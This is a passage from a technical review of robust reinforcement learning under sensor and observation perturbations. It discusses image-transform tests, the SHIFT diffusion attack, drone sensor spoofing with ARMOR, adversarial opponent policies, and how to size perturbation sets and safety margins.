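| Spoofing, missing data and other large attacks | Learned adversary and a policy with memory | Restrict the adversary to the measured channel, rate and duration |

The recommendation for bias and drift has the least evidence. The closest test is Liang and colleagues' work on temporally coupled disturbances, but the disturbances' rates of change did not come from a sensor.

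A real machine usually faces several of these disturbances. One workable approach is to include measured noise and a random bias in every training run and add a learned adversary in some. Starting with weak disturbances is safer. For Hopper and Ant, Nakanishi and colleagues held α at 8 for the first 250,000 steps and then gradually lowered it to 4, which made training steadier and the policies more robust.

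## When the perturbation set leaves out real disturbances

All the training methods in the previous section start from a chosen set of false observations. The training gives no guarantee about real disturbances outside that set, though the policy may cope with them anyway. Designers can't train on every fault and attack, so they have to rely on such transfer to some extent, but it is easy to overestimate how much of it will occur. Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, point out that papers often call a method robust to changed conditions after testing only a few changes.

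### Brightness, blur and small shifts

In the standard Atari tests, an adversary can change each pixel by one brightness level. A real camera is more likely to change the whole image at once, for example when its exposure adjusts or its mount tilts. In *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness*, Korkmaz (2023) applied such changes to conventionally trained policies and to policies trained with two robust methods, RADIAL and SA-DDQN. SA-DDQN uses Zhang and colleagues' penalty to train policies that choose from a list of actions.

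Korkmaz measured the damage as an impact:

I = (score without the change − score with it) / (score without the change − lowest possible score)

An impact of 0 means the change did no harm, and an impact of 1 means the policy got the lowest score the game allows. The table gives the mean over ten runs.

| Change to the image | BankHeist: SA-DDQN | BankHeist: RADIAL | BankHeist: conventional | Pong: SA-DDQN | Pong: RADIAL | Pong: conventional |
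|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness and contrast | 0.881 | 0.959 | 0.971 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.996 |
| Compression artefacts | 0.960 | 1.0 | 0.984 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.962 |
| Change of perspective | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.992 | 1.0 | 0.996 |
| Blur | 0.003 | 0.985 | 0.983 | 0.805 | 0.901 | 1.0 |
| Rotation | 1.0 | 0.992 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.99 |
| Shift | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.989 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Some of these changes are slight. In BankHeist, they rotated the image by 1.4° and shifted it by one pixel in each direction. The brightness change was larger. It mapped each pixel value s to ŝ = αs + β, where α sets the contrast and β the brightness, with α = 1.2 and β = 40 in BankHeist. If pixel values run from 0 to 255, a pixel at 100 moves to 160, and this change of 60 levels is 60 times the change that SA-DDQN trains against.

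Almost every policy collapsed, however it was trained. Korkmaz had reused the settings from a test of conventional policies, and they were too severe to separate the methods. The clear differences in the table favour robust training. The largest is for blur in BankHeist, which barely affected the SA-DDQN policy (0.003) but ruined the conventional one (0.983). The next three largest, for blur in Pong and brightness in BankHeist, also favour SA-DDQN or RADIAL.

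The evidence against robust training comes from gentler settings. When Korkmaz varied only the brightness, values of β from 3.1 to 20 had an impact close to 1 on the robustly trained policy and a negligible effect on the conventional one. The robust training had apparently created a weakness, because the conventional policy was fine without it. Otherwise, it would be unsurprising for a policy trained for errors of one level to fail at three. A passing cloud can easily change a camera image by more than three levels. Korkmaz reports the same ranking over a wide range of settings for contrast, rotation and compression.

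The weakness does not appear everywhere. In *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025) repeated several of these changes on Pong, where scores run from −21 to 21, and Freeway, a game about crossing a busy road. They compared a conventional policy with SA-DQN, a close relative of SA-DDQN.

| Change to the image | Pong: conventional | Pong: SA-DQN | Freeway: conventional | Freeway: SA-DQN |
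|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness and contrast | −21 | 11 | 23 | 25 |
| Blur | −21 | −20 | 18 | 27 |
| Rotation by 1° | −20 | −18 | 26.6 | 21 |
| Shift by one pixel | −21 | −21 | 26 | 24 |

Here robust training helped with brightness changes in both games, clearly in Pong, but hurt with rotation and shifts in Freeway. Together, the two papers show that a good score against pixel attacks is a poor predictor of how a policy will handle ordinary image changes. They also show that robust training can help or hurt with these changes, depending on the game, the method and the size of the change.

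### The frequency account

Korkmaz explains the brightness result by spatial frequency. Any image is a sum of wave patterns, from slow gradients across the whole picture (low frequencies) to fine grain (high frequencies). The Fourier transform F(u, v) gives the strength of the pattern with u waves in one direction and v in the other, and the energy at frequency f is

E(f) = Σ |F(u, v)|², summed over all patterns whose larger frequency is f

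Adding the same β to every pixel changes only the image's average brightness, which is its zero-frequency component. Pixel noise that independently moves each pixel of an 84 × 84 image up or down by one level at random typically changes that average by only 1/84 of a level. Most of the noise's energy is in fine-grained variation between pixels.

Training a policy against pixel attacks could make it more sensitive to brightness. Suppose a policy has to distinguish scene A, where two neighbouring pixels have levels 100 and 104, from scene B, where both have level 110. It can use the difference between the pixels (4 in A, 0 in B) with a threshold of 2, or their average (102 in A, 110 in B) with a threshold of 106. An adversary who can change each pixel by one level can cut the difference in scene A from 4 to 2, which reaches the threshold, but can only raise the average from 102 to 103. Training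 against this adversary therefore favours the average. If the whole image then becomes five levels brighter, the difference in scene A is still 4, but the average rises to 107, so a policy that uses the average misclassifies scene A as scene B.

In *Investigating Vulnerabilities of Deep Neural Policies*, Korkmaz (2021) searched for the smallest disturbance that would change a policy's action in three Atari games, changing each pixel by at most one brightness level. The energy of these disturbances lay at lower frequencies for SA-DDQN policies than for conventionally trained ones. Korkmaz also set each pixel to zero in turn and measured how much this lowered the value of the chosen action. In Freeway and RoadRunner, the two kinds of policy were sensitive to different parts of the image, so SA-DDQN training had moved the weak points as well as removing some.

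Image classifiers show a similar trade-off. *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (2019) found that adversarial training made classifiers better at handling noise and many kinds of blur but worse at handling fog and altered contrast, both of which mainly affect low frequencies. Accuracy under the most severe contrast change fell from 85.66% to 55.29%. Adding random low-frequency patterns to the training images did not solve the problem, and performance in fog even got worse. *Improving robustness against common corruptions with frequency biased models* (2021) explains that such patterns destroy the natural statistics of the images.

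The account fits SA-DDQN's resistance to blur, since blurring removes fine detail that the policy had presumably learned to ignore. It does not explain why RADIAL, which trains against the same kind of pixel change, did not resist blur in BankHeist, or why SA-DQN handled brightness better than the conventional policy in the retest. It is a reasonable guide to which changes to test, but the tests are still needed.

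An image transformation with limits on α and β is a better perturbation set for changes in brightness and contrast than a larger ball, which would also let the adversary change all 7,056 pixels independently.

### False images that look real

A disturbance can also fall outside the perturbation ball by replacing one plausible scene with another. Sun, Liu and colleagues built the SHIFT attack to do this. They argue that earlier attacks look weak against modern defences because changing every pixel a little rarely changes what the image shows. For example, a street scene with pixel changes of up to 15 levels is visibly grainy but still shows the pedestrians on the crossing.

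Distance is a poor guide to such differences. Suppose a car in Freeway covers 40 pixels and stands out from the road by 100 levels. Erasing it is a disturbance with a straight-line length of 100 × √40 ≈ 630 levels. Noise of 15 levels on every pixel has a length of 15 × 84 = 1,260, twice as much, although every car is still there. (By the ℓ∞ norm, the erased car is the larger disturbance, at 100 levels against 15.)

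Sun, Liu and colleagues define three properties of a false image in terms of valid states, which are the states that some policy could reach from the start of the task. For a false image s̃, D(s̃) is the set of valid states nearest to it.

- Semantic change: D(s̃) contains a state other than the true state s.
- History alignment: given the policy's last k observations, the probability that the next state is in D(s̃) is greater than zero.
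- Faithfulness: the last k observations stay close to the truth, so that ‖oᵢ − sᵢ‖₂, summed over those steps, is at most a chosen limit. Here oᵢ is the observation at step i and sᵢ the true state.

Light noise usually causes no semantic change, because the true state is still the valid state nearest to the noisy observation. Removing a car from the image does cause a semantic change, because a road without that car is also a valid state. If the car was in the middle of the screen a moment earlier, its disappearance also breaks history alignment. Strictly, moving a distant car by one pixel would count as a semantic change too, even if it made no difference to the right action. The definition therefore describes what a disturbance changes, but the attack uses the policy's own values to determine whether the change matters.

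### How SHIFT works and what it did

SHIFT generates its images with a diffusion model, a network that learns to turn random noise into realistic images in several steps. Sun, Liu and colleagues trained the model on undisturbed runs to predict the next frame from the previous four frames and actions. During an attack, SHIFT adjusts the image in two ways at each step. The first adjustment pushes the policy towards an action with a low expected return in the true state. The second keeps the false image realistic by reducing the error of an autoencoder, a network that compresses and rebuilds images and rebuilds unfamiliar ones badly.

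The attack has two versions. SHIFT-O starts from the true history. In a driving simulator, it removed pedestrians from a crossing and left the rest of the street unchanged. SHIFT-I starts from the false history that the policy has already received. In the same simulator, it made the car appear to be past the crossing before the car had reached it. SHIFT-O stays closer to the truth, but objects can vanish abruptly. SHIFT-I produces observations that are consistent with one another but can end up far from the truth, much like those from the illusory attacks described earlier, which do not scale to images.

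The main test used DP-DQN, a defence that cleans each observation with a diffusion model before a cautious policy acts on it. The table gives its Freeway scores over ten runs. For comparison, a conventional policy scored 34.1 when it was not under attack.

| Attack on DP-DQN | Score | Actions changed |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel changes up to 1/255 | 30.0 | 3.5% |
| Pixel changes up to 15/255 | 29.0 | 3.2% |
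| Rotation by 1° | 27.2 | 26.9% |
| Shift by one pixel | 26.8 | 22.1% |
| SHIFT-O | 21.8 | 22.8% |
| SHIFT-I | 10.6 | 51.4% |

Raising the pixel limit fifteenfold lowered the defence's score by only one point, but SHIFT-I cut it to 10.6. Anyone who tested only a range of radii would have seen an almost flat curve and might have wrongly concluded that the policy could withstand nearly anything. SHIFT-I succeeded because a denoiser replaces a damaged image with a plausible one nearby, so a false image that is already plausible passes through unchanged.

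Another diffusion-based defence, DMBP, had the same weakness in other tasks. In Pong, it scored 20.8 under a pixel attack but −20.0 under SHIFT-I. On a highway driving task, its return was 22.5 without an attack, 16.8 under one of Zhang and colleagues' attacks and 2.5 under SHIFT-I.

Although SA-DQN and WocaR-DQN, the version of WocaR-RL for such games, had trained only against small pixel changes, they had some protection against SHIFT-O. In Freeway, they scored 19.4 and 20.2, while a conventional policy scored 1.2. In Pong, however, all three policies scored −21. DMBP also performed well under Korkmaz's changes, although its diffusion model had learned only from clean images. With altered brightness, it scored 20 in Pong, against −21 for the conventional policy. DMBP depends only on the disturbed image being recognisably wrong, not on a particular type of noise.

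### Who could carry out such an attack

SHIFT assumes an attacker who knows the policy and its defences, sees the true state at every step and replaces the entire image. That assumption fits someone who controls the software between the camera and the policy, but not someone with a sticker or a projector, who can change only part of a scene and cannot redraw the whole street from the car's point of view 15 times a second.

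The results for occasional attacks need careful interpretation for the same reason. Sun, Liu and colleagues also tested both versions with attacks at only a quarter of the steps, and SHIFT-I remained just as damaging. But SHIFT-I keeps generating false images between those steps to keep the false sequence consistent, so the attacker still has to control every frame. SHIFT-O passes on the true image when it is not attacking, and at a quarter of the steps it left DP-DQN with a score of 28.0 in Freeway, hardly lower than under the pixel attack.

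Speed is another limit. Each false image took about 0.2 seconds to generate on a workstation with a powerful graphics card, which is too slow for a policy that acts ten times a second, though faster hardware would help. The defender may also have a wheel-speed sensor or radar, whose readings would contradict a camera image in which the car has already passed the crossing. SHIFT-I also becomes detectable once the policy receives a single true observation.

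For these reasons, SHIFT should not go into a perturbation set just because it defeats the available defences. An engineer first needs to identify a physical or technical route for the false image to reach the policy. If the only route is through the software, authentication may be a better response than training. But a semantic change does not always require access to the software. The laser attacks described earlier can hide a car from a lidar, and a learned detector can overlook a pedestrian without any attack. An engineer can add those errors to the set and limit them to what the laser or detector actually causes.

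A diffusion model could also be useful to testers without the part that steers it towards harm. If its training images include rain or dusk, it could produce realistic scenes in those conditions, which neither a norm ball nor a simple image transformation can describe.

### Sensors missing from the training attacks

The experiments so far all concern images. In *ARMOR*, Dash, Chan and colleagues (2025) tested transfer between sensors on a simulated quadcopter that had to fly to a goal, simulating a different attack on each of five sensors. For example, the position reading drifted by 1 to 20 m for up to a minute, and the gyroscope's reading oscillated by 1° to 90°. A flight succeeded if the drone finished within 5 m of its goal.

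One comparison policy used robust adversarial reinforcement learning (RARL), which trains a policy together with an adversary. In the main comparison, the RARL policy succeeded in 82% of flights under position spoofing and never crashed. Dash and colleagues then trained policies on attacks against one sensor and tested them on attacks against another. The table compares these results with the main ones and includes ARMOR, their own method.

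| Training attacks | Test attack | RARL: success | RARL: crashes | ARMOR: success | ARMOR: crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main comparison | Gyroscope | 78% | 0% | 83% | 0% |
| Position only | Gyroscope | 0% | 60% | 60% | 0% |
| Position only | Gyroscope and accelerometer | 0% | 75% | 50% | 10% |
| Main comparison | Position | 82% | 0% | 87% | 0% |
| Gyroscope only | Position | 5% | 70% | 70% | 5% |
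| Gyroscope only | Position and accelerometer | 5% | 80% | 55% | 8% |

The RARL policy trained only on position attacks never reached the goal when the attack targeted the gyroscope. A likely explanation is that the two attacks call for opposite responses. A drone should rely more on its motion sensors when its position reading is false but less when its gyroscope reading is false, so training on one attack may teach the policy to respond wrongly to the other.

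Even a change in the timing of the same sensor's errors can make a policy fail more often. Dash and colleagues also tested position errors that built up gradually, either steadily or in small steps, within the same range of sizes as before. RARL's success rate fell from 82% to 63%, and its crash rate rose from zero to 18%.

### ARMOR's teacher and student

ARMOR's two-stage training is meant to improve transfer by teaching the policy to act on an estimate of the drone's condition instead of the raw readings. An encoder, a network that compresses its input, produces this estimate as a short list of numbers, along with a measure of their uncertainty.

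In the first stage, a teacher encoder receives the sensor readings along with details of the attack from the simulator. These details might be that the position sensor is under attack, that its reading is off by 5 m along one axis, and that the attack lasts 10 seconds. The policy learns to fly using the teacher's output. Because the attack details identify the false readings, the policy can learn good responses without also having to detect the attack.

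A real drone has no such information, so the second stage trains a student encoder that receives only the last 200 steps of sensor readings. The student learns to minimise

‖l − l̄‖² + ‖a(l) − a(l̄)‖² + the error in identifying the attack

where l is the student's output, l̄ is the teacher's, and a(·) is the action the policy takes on each. The policy itself stays the same. On the real drone, the student takes the teacher's place.

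ARMOR transferred much better than RARL, but its success rate still fell substantially. Training only on position attacks lowered its success rate under gyroscope attacks from 83% to 60%, and training only on gyroscope attacks lowered its success rate under position attacks from 87% to 70%. When two sensors were attacked, the success rates were 50% and 55%, respectively. ARMOR avoided most crashes, which may matter more than reaching the goal.

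The history of 200 steps probably explains part of the advantage, but the experiment does not separate its effect from the teacher's. Dash and colleagues would have needed to test a policy with the same memory and no teacher. RARL is also a fairly weak baseline here. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) note in *Adversarial Policies* that the adversary in the original version of RARL pushes the robot instead of falsifying its sensors. Combining the learned adversaries of the previous section with a policy that has memory would have provided a harder comparison.

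All the results come from one simulated drone, and Dash and colleagues do not report how many flights each percentage is based on. Even with only 20 flights, a policy with a true success rate above 14% would have less than a 5% chance of failing every time. The drop from 78% to 0% is therefore too large to be due to chance, but ARMOR's lead of a few points over RARL in the main comparison could be.

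### When every reading is correct

An attack can make a policy fail even when its sensor readings are accurate. Gleave and colleagues showed this with pairs of simulated humanoid robots that compete in simple games. In one game, a runner has to cross a line and a blocker has to stop it. The runner observes its own joints and the position of the blocker's joints, and nobody alters those readings.

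Gleave and colleagues kept the runner's policy fixed and trained a new blocker against it. The blocker could observe the runner's actions but could not see inside its network. It trained for less than 3% as many steps as the runner had. An ordinary blocker won 47% of games, while the new one won 86%. The new blocker lay on the ground in contorted positions throughout, and the runner fell over without being touched.

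To find the cause, the team replaced the runner's view of the blocker with a fixed, normal starting position. The runner then won 99% of games against the new blocker, which had been beating it. The same change made the runner worse against an ordinary blocker, and it lost 78% of those games. The new blocker had therefore been winning by influencing what the runner observed. Unusual behavior alone was not enough to win, since blockers that moved at random or not at all won less than 1% of games.

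This opponent doesn't disturb the policy's observation, which equals the true state. Even the smallest perturbation set, which contains only the true state, therefore includes everything the policy receives. A policy could meet a strict requirement on sensor error and still lose to this opponent. The threat model needs a separate entry for what other people and machines can do in the policy's surroundings. For a car, that might cover how a pedestrian could stand or how another driver could behave.

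The attack's success depended on how much of the observation the opponent controlled. In a wrestling game between humanoids, the observation included 24 readings of the opponent's joint positions. When four-legged robots played the same game, it included 15, and the attack was much less successful. This comparison covers only one pair of robot types, and they differ in more than the number of readings.

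Training the runner against the new blocker cut that blocker's win rate to around 10%. But when Gleave and colleagues trained another blocker against the improved runner, it won at least as often as the first had, this time by lying down to trip the runner. That may count as progress, because the second blocker physically obstructs the runner instead of confusing it by how it looks. The training also made the runner worse against ordinary blockers. A runner trained only against the unusual blocker could no longer handle an ordinary one, and a runner trained against both lost to the ordinary one in 57% of games, up from 48% before.

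### When robustness carries over

Larger robot models show similar gaps. A vision-language-action model is a large network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. *RobustVLA* (Guo, Wu et al., 2025) tested such models under 17 disturbances, including one model with an add-on called BYOVLA, which repaints distracting parts of the image. The add-on raised success by 22.3% with dead pixels and by 7.3% with random noise, but by only 4.0% on average over all the image faults. This difference shows how little a gain may transfer even between faults in the same camera. The add-on did not help with disturbances to the instruction or the robot's movements, which is unsurprising because it only edits images.

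The weakest channel also differs between models, so finding it for one model doesn't identify it for the next. In *LIBERO-MOR* (2026), a benchmark with 22 disturbances, UniVLA did worst with disturbed images and kept 39.5% of its normal performance, while AVA-VLA did worst with disturbed readings of the robot's joints and kept 41.9%. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) reports that changes in the camera's viewpoint and the robot's starting position hurt most models more than changes in the wording of instructions.

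Robustness does transfer to some disturbances outside the perturbation set. SA-DDQN's training on pixel changes protected it from blur in BankHeist, DMBP's clean training images helped it with altered brightness, and ARMOR kept most of its performance when the attack moved to another sensor. In each case, the response that the policy or its defence had learned also suited the new disturbance. Ignoring fine detail helps with both pixel noise and blur. Trusting the gyroscope helps with position spoofing but does harm when the gyroscope is under attack. This is only a rule of thumb, and RADIAL's failure under blur is an exception, but it predicts these results better than the size of the disturbance does.

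The rule is most useful for deciding what to leave out of training. An engineer might reasonably skip a disturbance that requires the same response as one already in the set, and then test the trained policy on it. If two disturbances require opposite responses, the training set needs to include both, and the policy needs a way to tell them apart, such as memory or an additional sensor.

Training on many disturbances takes longer, and some of them may need little practice. Guo and colleagues therefore treat the choice of disturbance as a multi-armed bandit problem. Their method keeps a running estimate of how much harm each disturbance does and usually trains on the most harmful one, while occasionally trying those it has sampled less. Across the 17 disturbances, it raised the success rate by 12.6 percentage points for one model and 10.4 for another. However, it can choose only among disturbances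 already on the list, so it does not train on real ones that the list omits.

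## When the perturbation set is too harsh

A perturbation set can include disturbances that no sensor or attacker would produce. A policy may then fail the requirement because of disturbances it will never encounter, or pass by becoming so cautious that it does its job badly.

### Random and chosen errors at the same radius

In 2020, Zhang and colleagues tested their PPO policies against both uniform random noise and deliberate attacks, using the same perturbation ball for each. The last column of the table gives the lowest return across all five kinds of disturbance.

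| Robot and training | No disturbance | Random noise | Strongest attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d, conventional | 4,620 | 4,480 | 914 |
| Walker2d, penalty (convex relaxation) | 4,487 | 4,475 | 2,076 |
| Hopper, conventional | 3,168 | 2,915 | 734 |
| Hopper, penalty (noisy search) | 3,523 | 3,080 | 1,403 |
| Hopper, penalty (convex relaxation) | 3,704 | 3,709 | 1,224 |

Noise reduced the conventional Walker2d policy's return by 3%, while the strongest attack reduced it by 80%. Worst-case return therefore predicts performance under noise poorly. The two Walker2d policies did equally well under noise, although one had more than twice the other's worst-case return. The ranking of the two robust Hopper policies under noise is the reverse of their worst-case ranking, so someone choosing between them for a robot with noisy sensors and no attackers would pick the worse one by looking at the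 last column.

Much of the gap arises because an adversary can push every reading the same way, as at the corners of the box described earlier, while independent errors mostly cancel. If a policy's command responds equally to all its readings, the adversary can shift that command about 7 times as far as typical random noise does on Walker2d, and 34 times as far on Humanoid. Random noise also changes direction at every step, so the robot has a chance to recover.

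### When the radius makes a sensor useless

The earlier three-state example shows what happens when the set is far too large. The states form a ring, and in each one the policy can stay or move to the next. It earns 1 for leaving state 1 or for staying in state 2 or 3. The best ordinary policy leaves state 1 and stays in the other two states. With a discount factor of 0.99, it is worth 100 from any starting state.

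The adversary can report any state. In state 1 it reports state 2, so the policy stays and earns nothing. In states 2 and 3 it reports state 1, so the policy moves on and again earns nothing. The table compares this policy with four that ignore the reported state, so the adversary cannot affect them.

| Policy | Value from state 1 | From state 2 | From state 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best ordinary policy | 0 | 0 | 0 |
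| Always stay | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Always move on | 34 | 33 | 33 |
| Choose by coin flip | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Stay with probability 0.9 | 61 | 66 | 63 |

An ordinary MDP has a policy that is best from every state. Zhang and colleagues used this example to prove that a state-adversarial MDP may not, at least among policies that always apply the same rule to the current observation. A policy that was best from every state would have to earn 100 from states 2 and 3, as "always stay" does. It could do that only by staying whatever the reading, because the adversary can report any state when the agent is in state 2 or 3. But then it would also stay in state 1 and earn nothing, while the coin flip earns 50 from there, so the engineer has to decide which starting states matter most.

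For a real sensor, the perturbation set is too harsh when its radius is large enough that states needing different actions can produce the same reading. If the set allows position errors of 0.85 m, the freeway tolerance in the first example, a car at the left limit and a car at the right limit can both appear to be centred. They need opposite steering, but a policy that acts only on this reading gives them the same command, however much it is trained.

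Whether the set is too harsh depends on the sensor. A smartphone's position can be wrong by several metres, so the failure is a good reason to add a camera. If the receiver is accurate to a few centimetres, the policy fails only because of the chosen radius.

The conflict may disappear when the perturbation set is small. *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Q-learning with Bellman Infinity-error* (2024) assumes that small disturbances leave the best action unchanged, and proves that the best ordinary policy is then the best robust one too. The result covers policies that choose from a list of actions. The three-state example violates the assumption, and a car that steers continuously can satisfy it only approximately, because its best command changes slightly with its position.

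A policy can fail even within a small perturbation set because of how it was trained. According to *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error* (2025), even when a policy's value estimates are very accurate on average, every state can have a damaging false observation nearby. Failure at a small radius is therefore weak evidence that the requirement is too harsh.

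### What caution costs

One way to judge the cost of robust training is to ask how often attacks would have to occur for it to pay off. If training lowers the ordinary return by C and raises the return under attack by G, the average return improves only when the share of runs under attack exceeds

q = C / (C + G)

The table applies this to results from Andam and colleagues for the robots and from Zhang and colleagues for the video games.

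| Task | Change in training | Ordinary return | Return under attack | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d | WocaR-RL, penalty added | 6,403 → 4,800 | 185 → 4,444 | 27% |
| Hopper | Penalty, weight set automatically | 3,555 → 2,276 | 1,129 → 1,074 | Never pays |
| HalfCheetah | RADIAL, penalty added | 4,054 → 5,272 | 4,028 → 4,614 | Always pays |
| Freeway | Conventional to SA-DQN | 34 → 30 | 0 → 30 | 12% |
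| BankHeist | Conventional to SA-DQN | 1,308 → 1,235 | 56 → 1,232 | 6% |

The Hopper policy lost over a third of its ordinary return and gained nothing in exchange. On Walker2d, the penalty is worthwhile if more than about a quarter of runs face the strongest attack, but few machines face it that often.

Average return is a reasonable measure for a game, but it can be the wrong one for a machine. If a low return means that a robot falls on somebody, the engineer should accept the performance loss at a much lower share. However, G is measured under the strongest attack. Against noise, the gain can be close to zero, as it was for the Walker2d policies in the first table, and then even a small performance loss is hard to justify.

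A drop in performance does not by itself prove that the perturbation set is too large. The radius in the two games was a single brightness level, which is hardly excessive.

Earlier work on robots that use cameras was more discouraging. *Adversarial Training is Not Ready for Robot Learning* (2021) reports that adversarial training had unwanted side effects on the behaviour of an autonomous carrier robot, and that even the best policies could be made to crash. *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness-Accuracy Tradeoff in Robot Learning* (Lechner, Amini and colleagues, 2022) tested newer methods on driving, navigation and gesture recognition, and the loss in ordinary accuracy was still about ten times the gain in robustness. The methods in the table above do better, though in simulation.

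### Weakening the adversary during training

If training against the worst case makes a policy too cautious, the obvious remedy is to train against milder perturbations. *Revisiting Domain Randomization via Relaxed State-Adversarial Policy Optimization* (Lien, Hsieh and Wang, 2023) shows the problem in a small grid with a goal and a trap. After each move, training replaces the value of the cell the agent has reached with the value of the worst cell nearby. A cell next to the goal therefore never gets credit for leading there, so the goal's value does not spread across the grid. The trained agent ended up heading for the trap. The radius could not be reduced, because the smallest possible disturbance in a grid is one cell.

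Their remedy is to mix the two outcomes:

next value = α × (value of the state reached) + (1 − α) × (value of the worst state nearby)

If the state reached is worth 10 and its worst neighbour is worth 4, an α of 0.5 gives a value of 7. The program adjusts α during training to raise a proven lower bound on the worst-case return. On Hopper without a disturbance, conventional training scored 3,330, worst-case training 2,644 and the relaxed version 3,301. Under attack at the training radius, the relaxed version scored highest, with 1,244 against 773 for worst-case training.

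This method changes the robot's true state instead of its observation, so these figures are weak evidence about sensor errors. However, Lien and colleagues also combined it with Zhang and colleagues' penalty, which does apply to observations, and the combination did better than the penalty alone in most tasks.

A single α treats every state alike, although a large error may be harmless in an open field and fatal on a narrow bridge. Schott, Gherbi and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning*, therefore let the strength of the attack vary with the state. If N is the best return possible without an attack and W the best possible under the worst one, the adversary may use only attacks that leave a return of at least

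W + α(N − W)

within reach of a policy adapted to the attack. With N = 100, W = 20 and α = 0.6, at least 68 must remain achievable. The attack can then be strong in the field but has to weaken on the bridge if there is no other way across.

The value of α also determines when the policy learns to take a detour. Ignoring a correction term, the policy chooses the safer route if the reward it gains in the worst case is more than α/(1 − α) times the reward it gives up in ordinary conditions. At α = 0.6 the factor is 1.5, so a detour that loses 10 in ordinary conditions must gain more than 15 in the worst case. If the perturbation set is so large that the worst attack destroys all reward everywhere, no route is safer than another, and the policy learns no detours.

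A neural network estimates the return for each attack strength. The program tries 40 strengths and picks the largest that meets the condition. It then samples strengths around that value so that about 1% of attacks exceed it. Schott and colleagues started from a conventional HalfCheetah policy and trained it further in this way. Policies trained at one fixed radius did well mainly at that radius. Training with randomly chosen radii gave broader robustness, and the new method with α = 0.6 did better still, both with and without an attack. The evidence comes from one simulated robot and three training runs per setting.

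This is a training method and should not define the requirement. A real sensor's errors do not shrink because the robot is on a bridge. The racing drone described earlier had its worst sensor errors during its hardest manoeuvres, where a reward-preserving attack would probably be weakest. A policy trained this way still has to be tested against the measured errors at full size.

Another option is to limit the total disturbance over a run, as in the budgets discussed earlier. *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026) allows any ℓp norm for the total. Raising p from 2 to 10 reduces the budget from 32 m to 2 m for the earlier example of a constant 1 m error over 1,000 steps, which limits any single jump much more tightly.

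### Switching between policies in service

Each of these methods produces one policy that has to suit both calm and hostile conditions. *Beyond Worst-case Attacks* (Liu, Deng and colleagues, 2024) instead trains several policies and has the machine determine which one works. The paper argues that real attacks are rarely the worst possible, partly because an attacker first has to get past the sensors' protections.

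Training adds one policy at a time. Each new policy must outperform all the existing ones against at least one attacker, so the collection contains no near-duplicates. Once deployed, the program draws a policy at the start of each run and records the return. It then raises the probability of policies that have done well, and gives more weight to the returns of rarely used policies to make up for their few trials.

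With five policies, the method scored 6,319 on Walker2d without an attack, against 3,842 to 4,178 for three methods that train for the worst case. Under the strongest attack it scored 5,803, against 1,224 to 2,722 for the other three. This second comparison may make the method look better than it is, because the much larger search by Andam and colleagues cut their WocaR-RL policy to 185 on the same robot, and a similar search might also find stronger attacks on the five policies.

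The main drawback is the time needed to learn which policy to use. Finding the best one took up to about 800 runs. The proven limit on the average loss over T runs, compared with always using the best of K policies, is

2H √(K log K / T)

where H is the number of steps per run and each step earns at most 1. For five policies and 800 runs, this is still 20% of the largest possible return. A warehouse robot that repeats a short task might manage 800 runs in a few days, but a drone that crashes on its first run under attack has learned too late. The machine also has to measure its own return, which may be difficult if its sensors are the thing under attack. Training takes about twice as long as for the rival methods.

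Liu and colleagues also proved that no method can adapt efficiently in every case if it has to compete with all possible policies. Their proof relies on an adversary that can swap states with very different rewards and dynamics, so it may not apply when the set is small and the robot's behaviour changes smoothly, which is another advantage of a set that excludes such swaps.

### Does harsh training help anyway?

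Worst-case training sometimes improves performance even without a disturbance. On Humanoid, Zhang and colleagues' penalty raised the undisturbed return from 5,271 to 6,624. They suggest that a robust objective helps because Humanoid has many sensor readings and is hard to train. Lien and colleagues' worst-case baseline also beat conventional training on HalfCheetah (6,157 against 5,286) and Walker2d.

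These gains are real, but some may come from weak starting points. Nakanishi and colleagues used a different algorithm to train a conventional HalfCheetah policy that had more than twice the return, and robust training lowered it. A penalty can still be worth using just because it steadies a poorly trained policy. In that case, the engineer can choose the penalty's radius by ordinary performance, like any other training setting, and leave it out of the robustness requirement.

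A better argument for a larger set is that measurements are incomplete. Test runs are few, new sensors differ from old ones, and nobody records every condition, so a set that exactly fits the recorded errors will probably be too small once the policy is deployed. This is a good reason to add a margin, but it doesn't determine how large the margin should be.

### Justified and arbitrary margins

A justified margin has a cause that someone can name and a size that someone can check. Suppose the largest position error in the calibration runs was 0.30 m, and the engineer adds these allowances:

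| Reason for the allowance | Size |
|---|---|
| Accuracy of the reference instrument | 0.05 m |
| Differences between individual receivers | 0.10 m |
| Position of the antenna on the roof | 0.05 m |

Adding them all gives a limit of 0.50 m, which is within the freeway tolerance of 0.85 m but just over the 0.48 m for local roads. Plain addition assumes that all three are at their worst and point the same way. If they are independent, the engineer might combine them as √(0.05² + 0.10² + 0.05²) ≈ 0.12 m, which gives a limit of 0.42 m, within both tolerances. The lower limit is easier to exceed, so the choice between the two methods should depend on how serious a failure would be.

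Doubling the measured error would give 0.60 m. The car would fail on local roads, and the engineer would not know what to fix. With the itemised margin, the engineer can see that testing more receivers or mounting the antenna more precisely could help. A margin for incomplete measurement should also shrink as the measurements improve, and one that would stay the same with ten times as much data is probably there out of habit.

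The margin should have the same form as its cause. A badly placed antenna causes a constant offset, so its 0.05 m belongs in the limit on bias. It doesn't justify multiplying the whole ball by a safety factor, which would also give the adversary more freedom to make the reading jump and widen the limits for the wheel-speed sensor.

It also helps to measure how much error the finished policy can tolerate. A policy that fails at one radius also fails at every larger one, so a tester can find the limit by repeatedly halving an interval, much as *Robustness Analysis of POMDP Policies to Observation Perturbations* (2026) proposes. Five tests narrow an interval of 0 to 1.6 m down to one 5 cm wide. If the tests use a learned adversary, the measured limit is likely to be too high, because the adversary may miss the worst attack.

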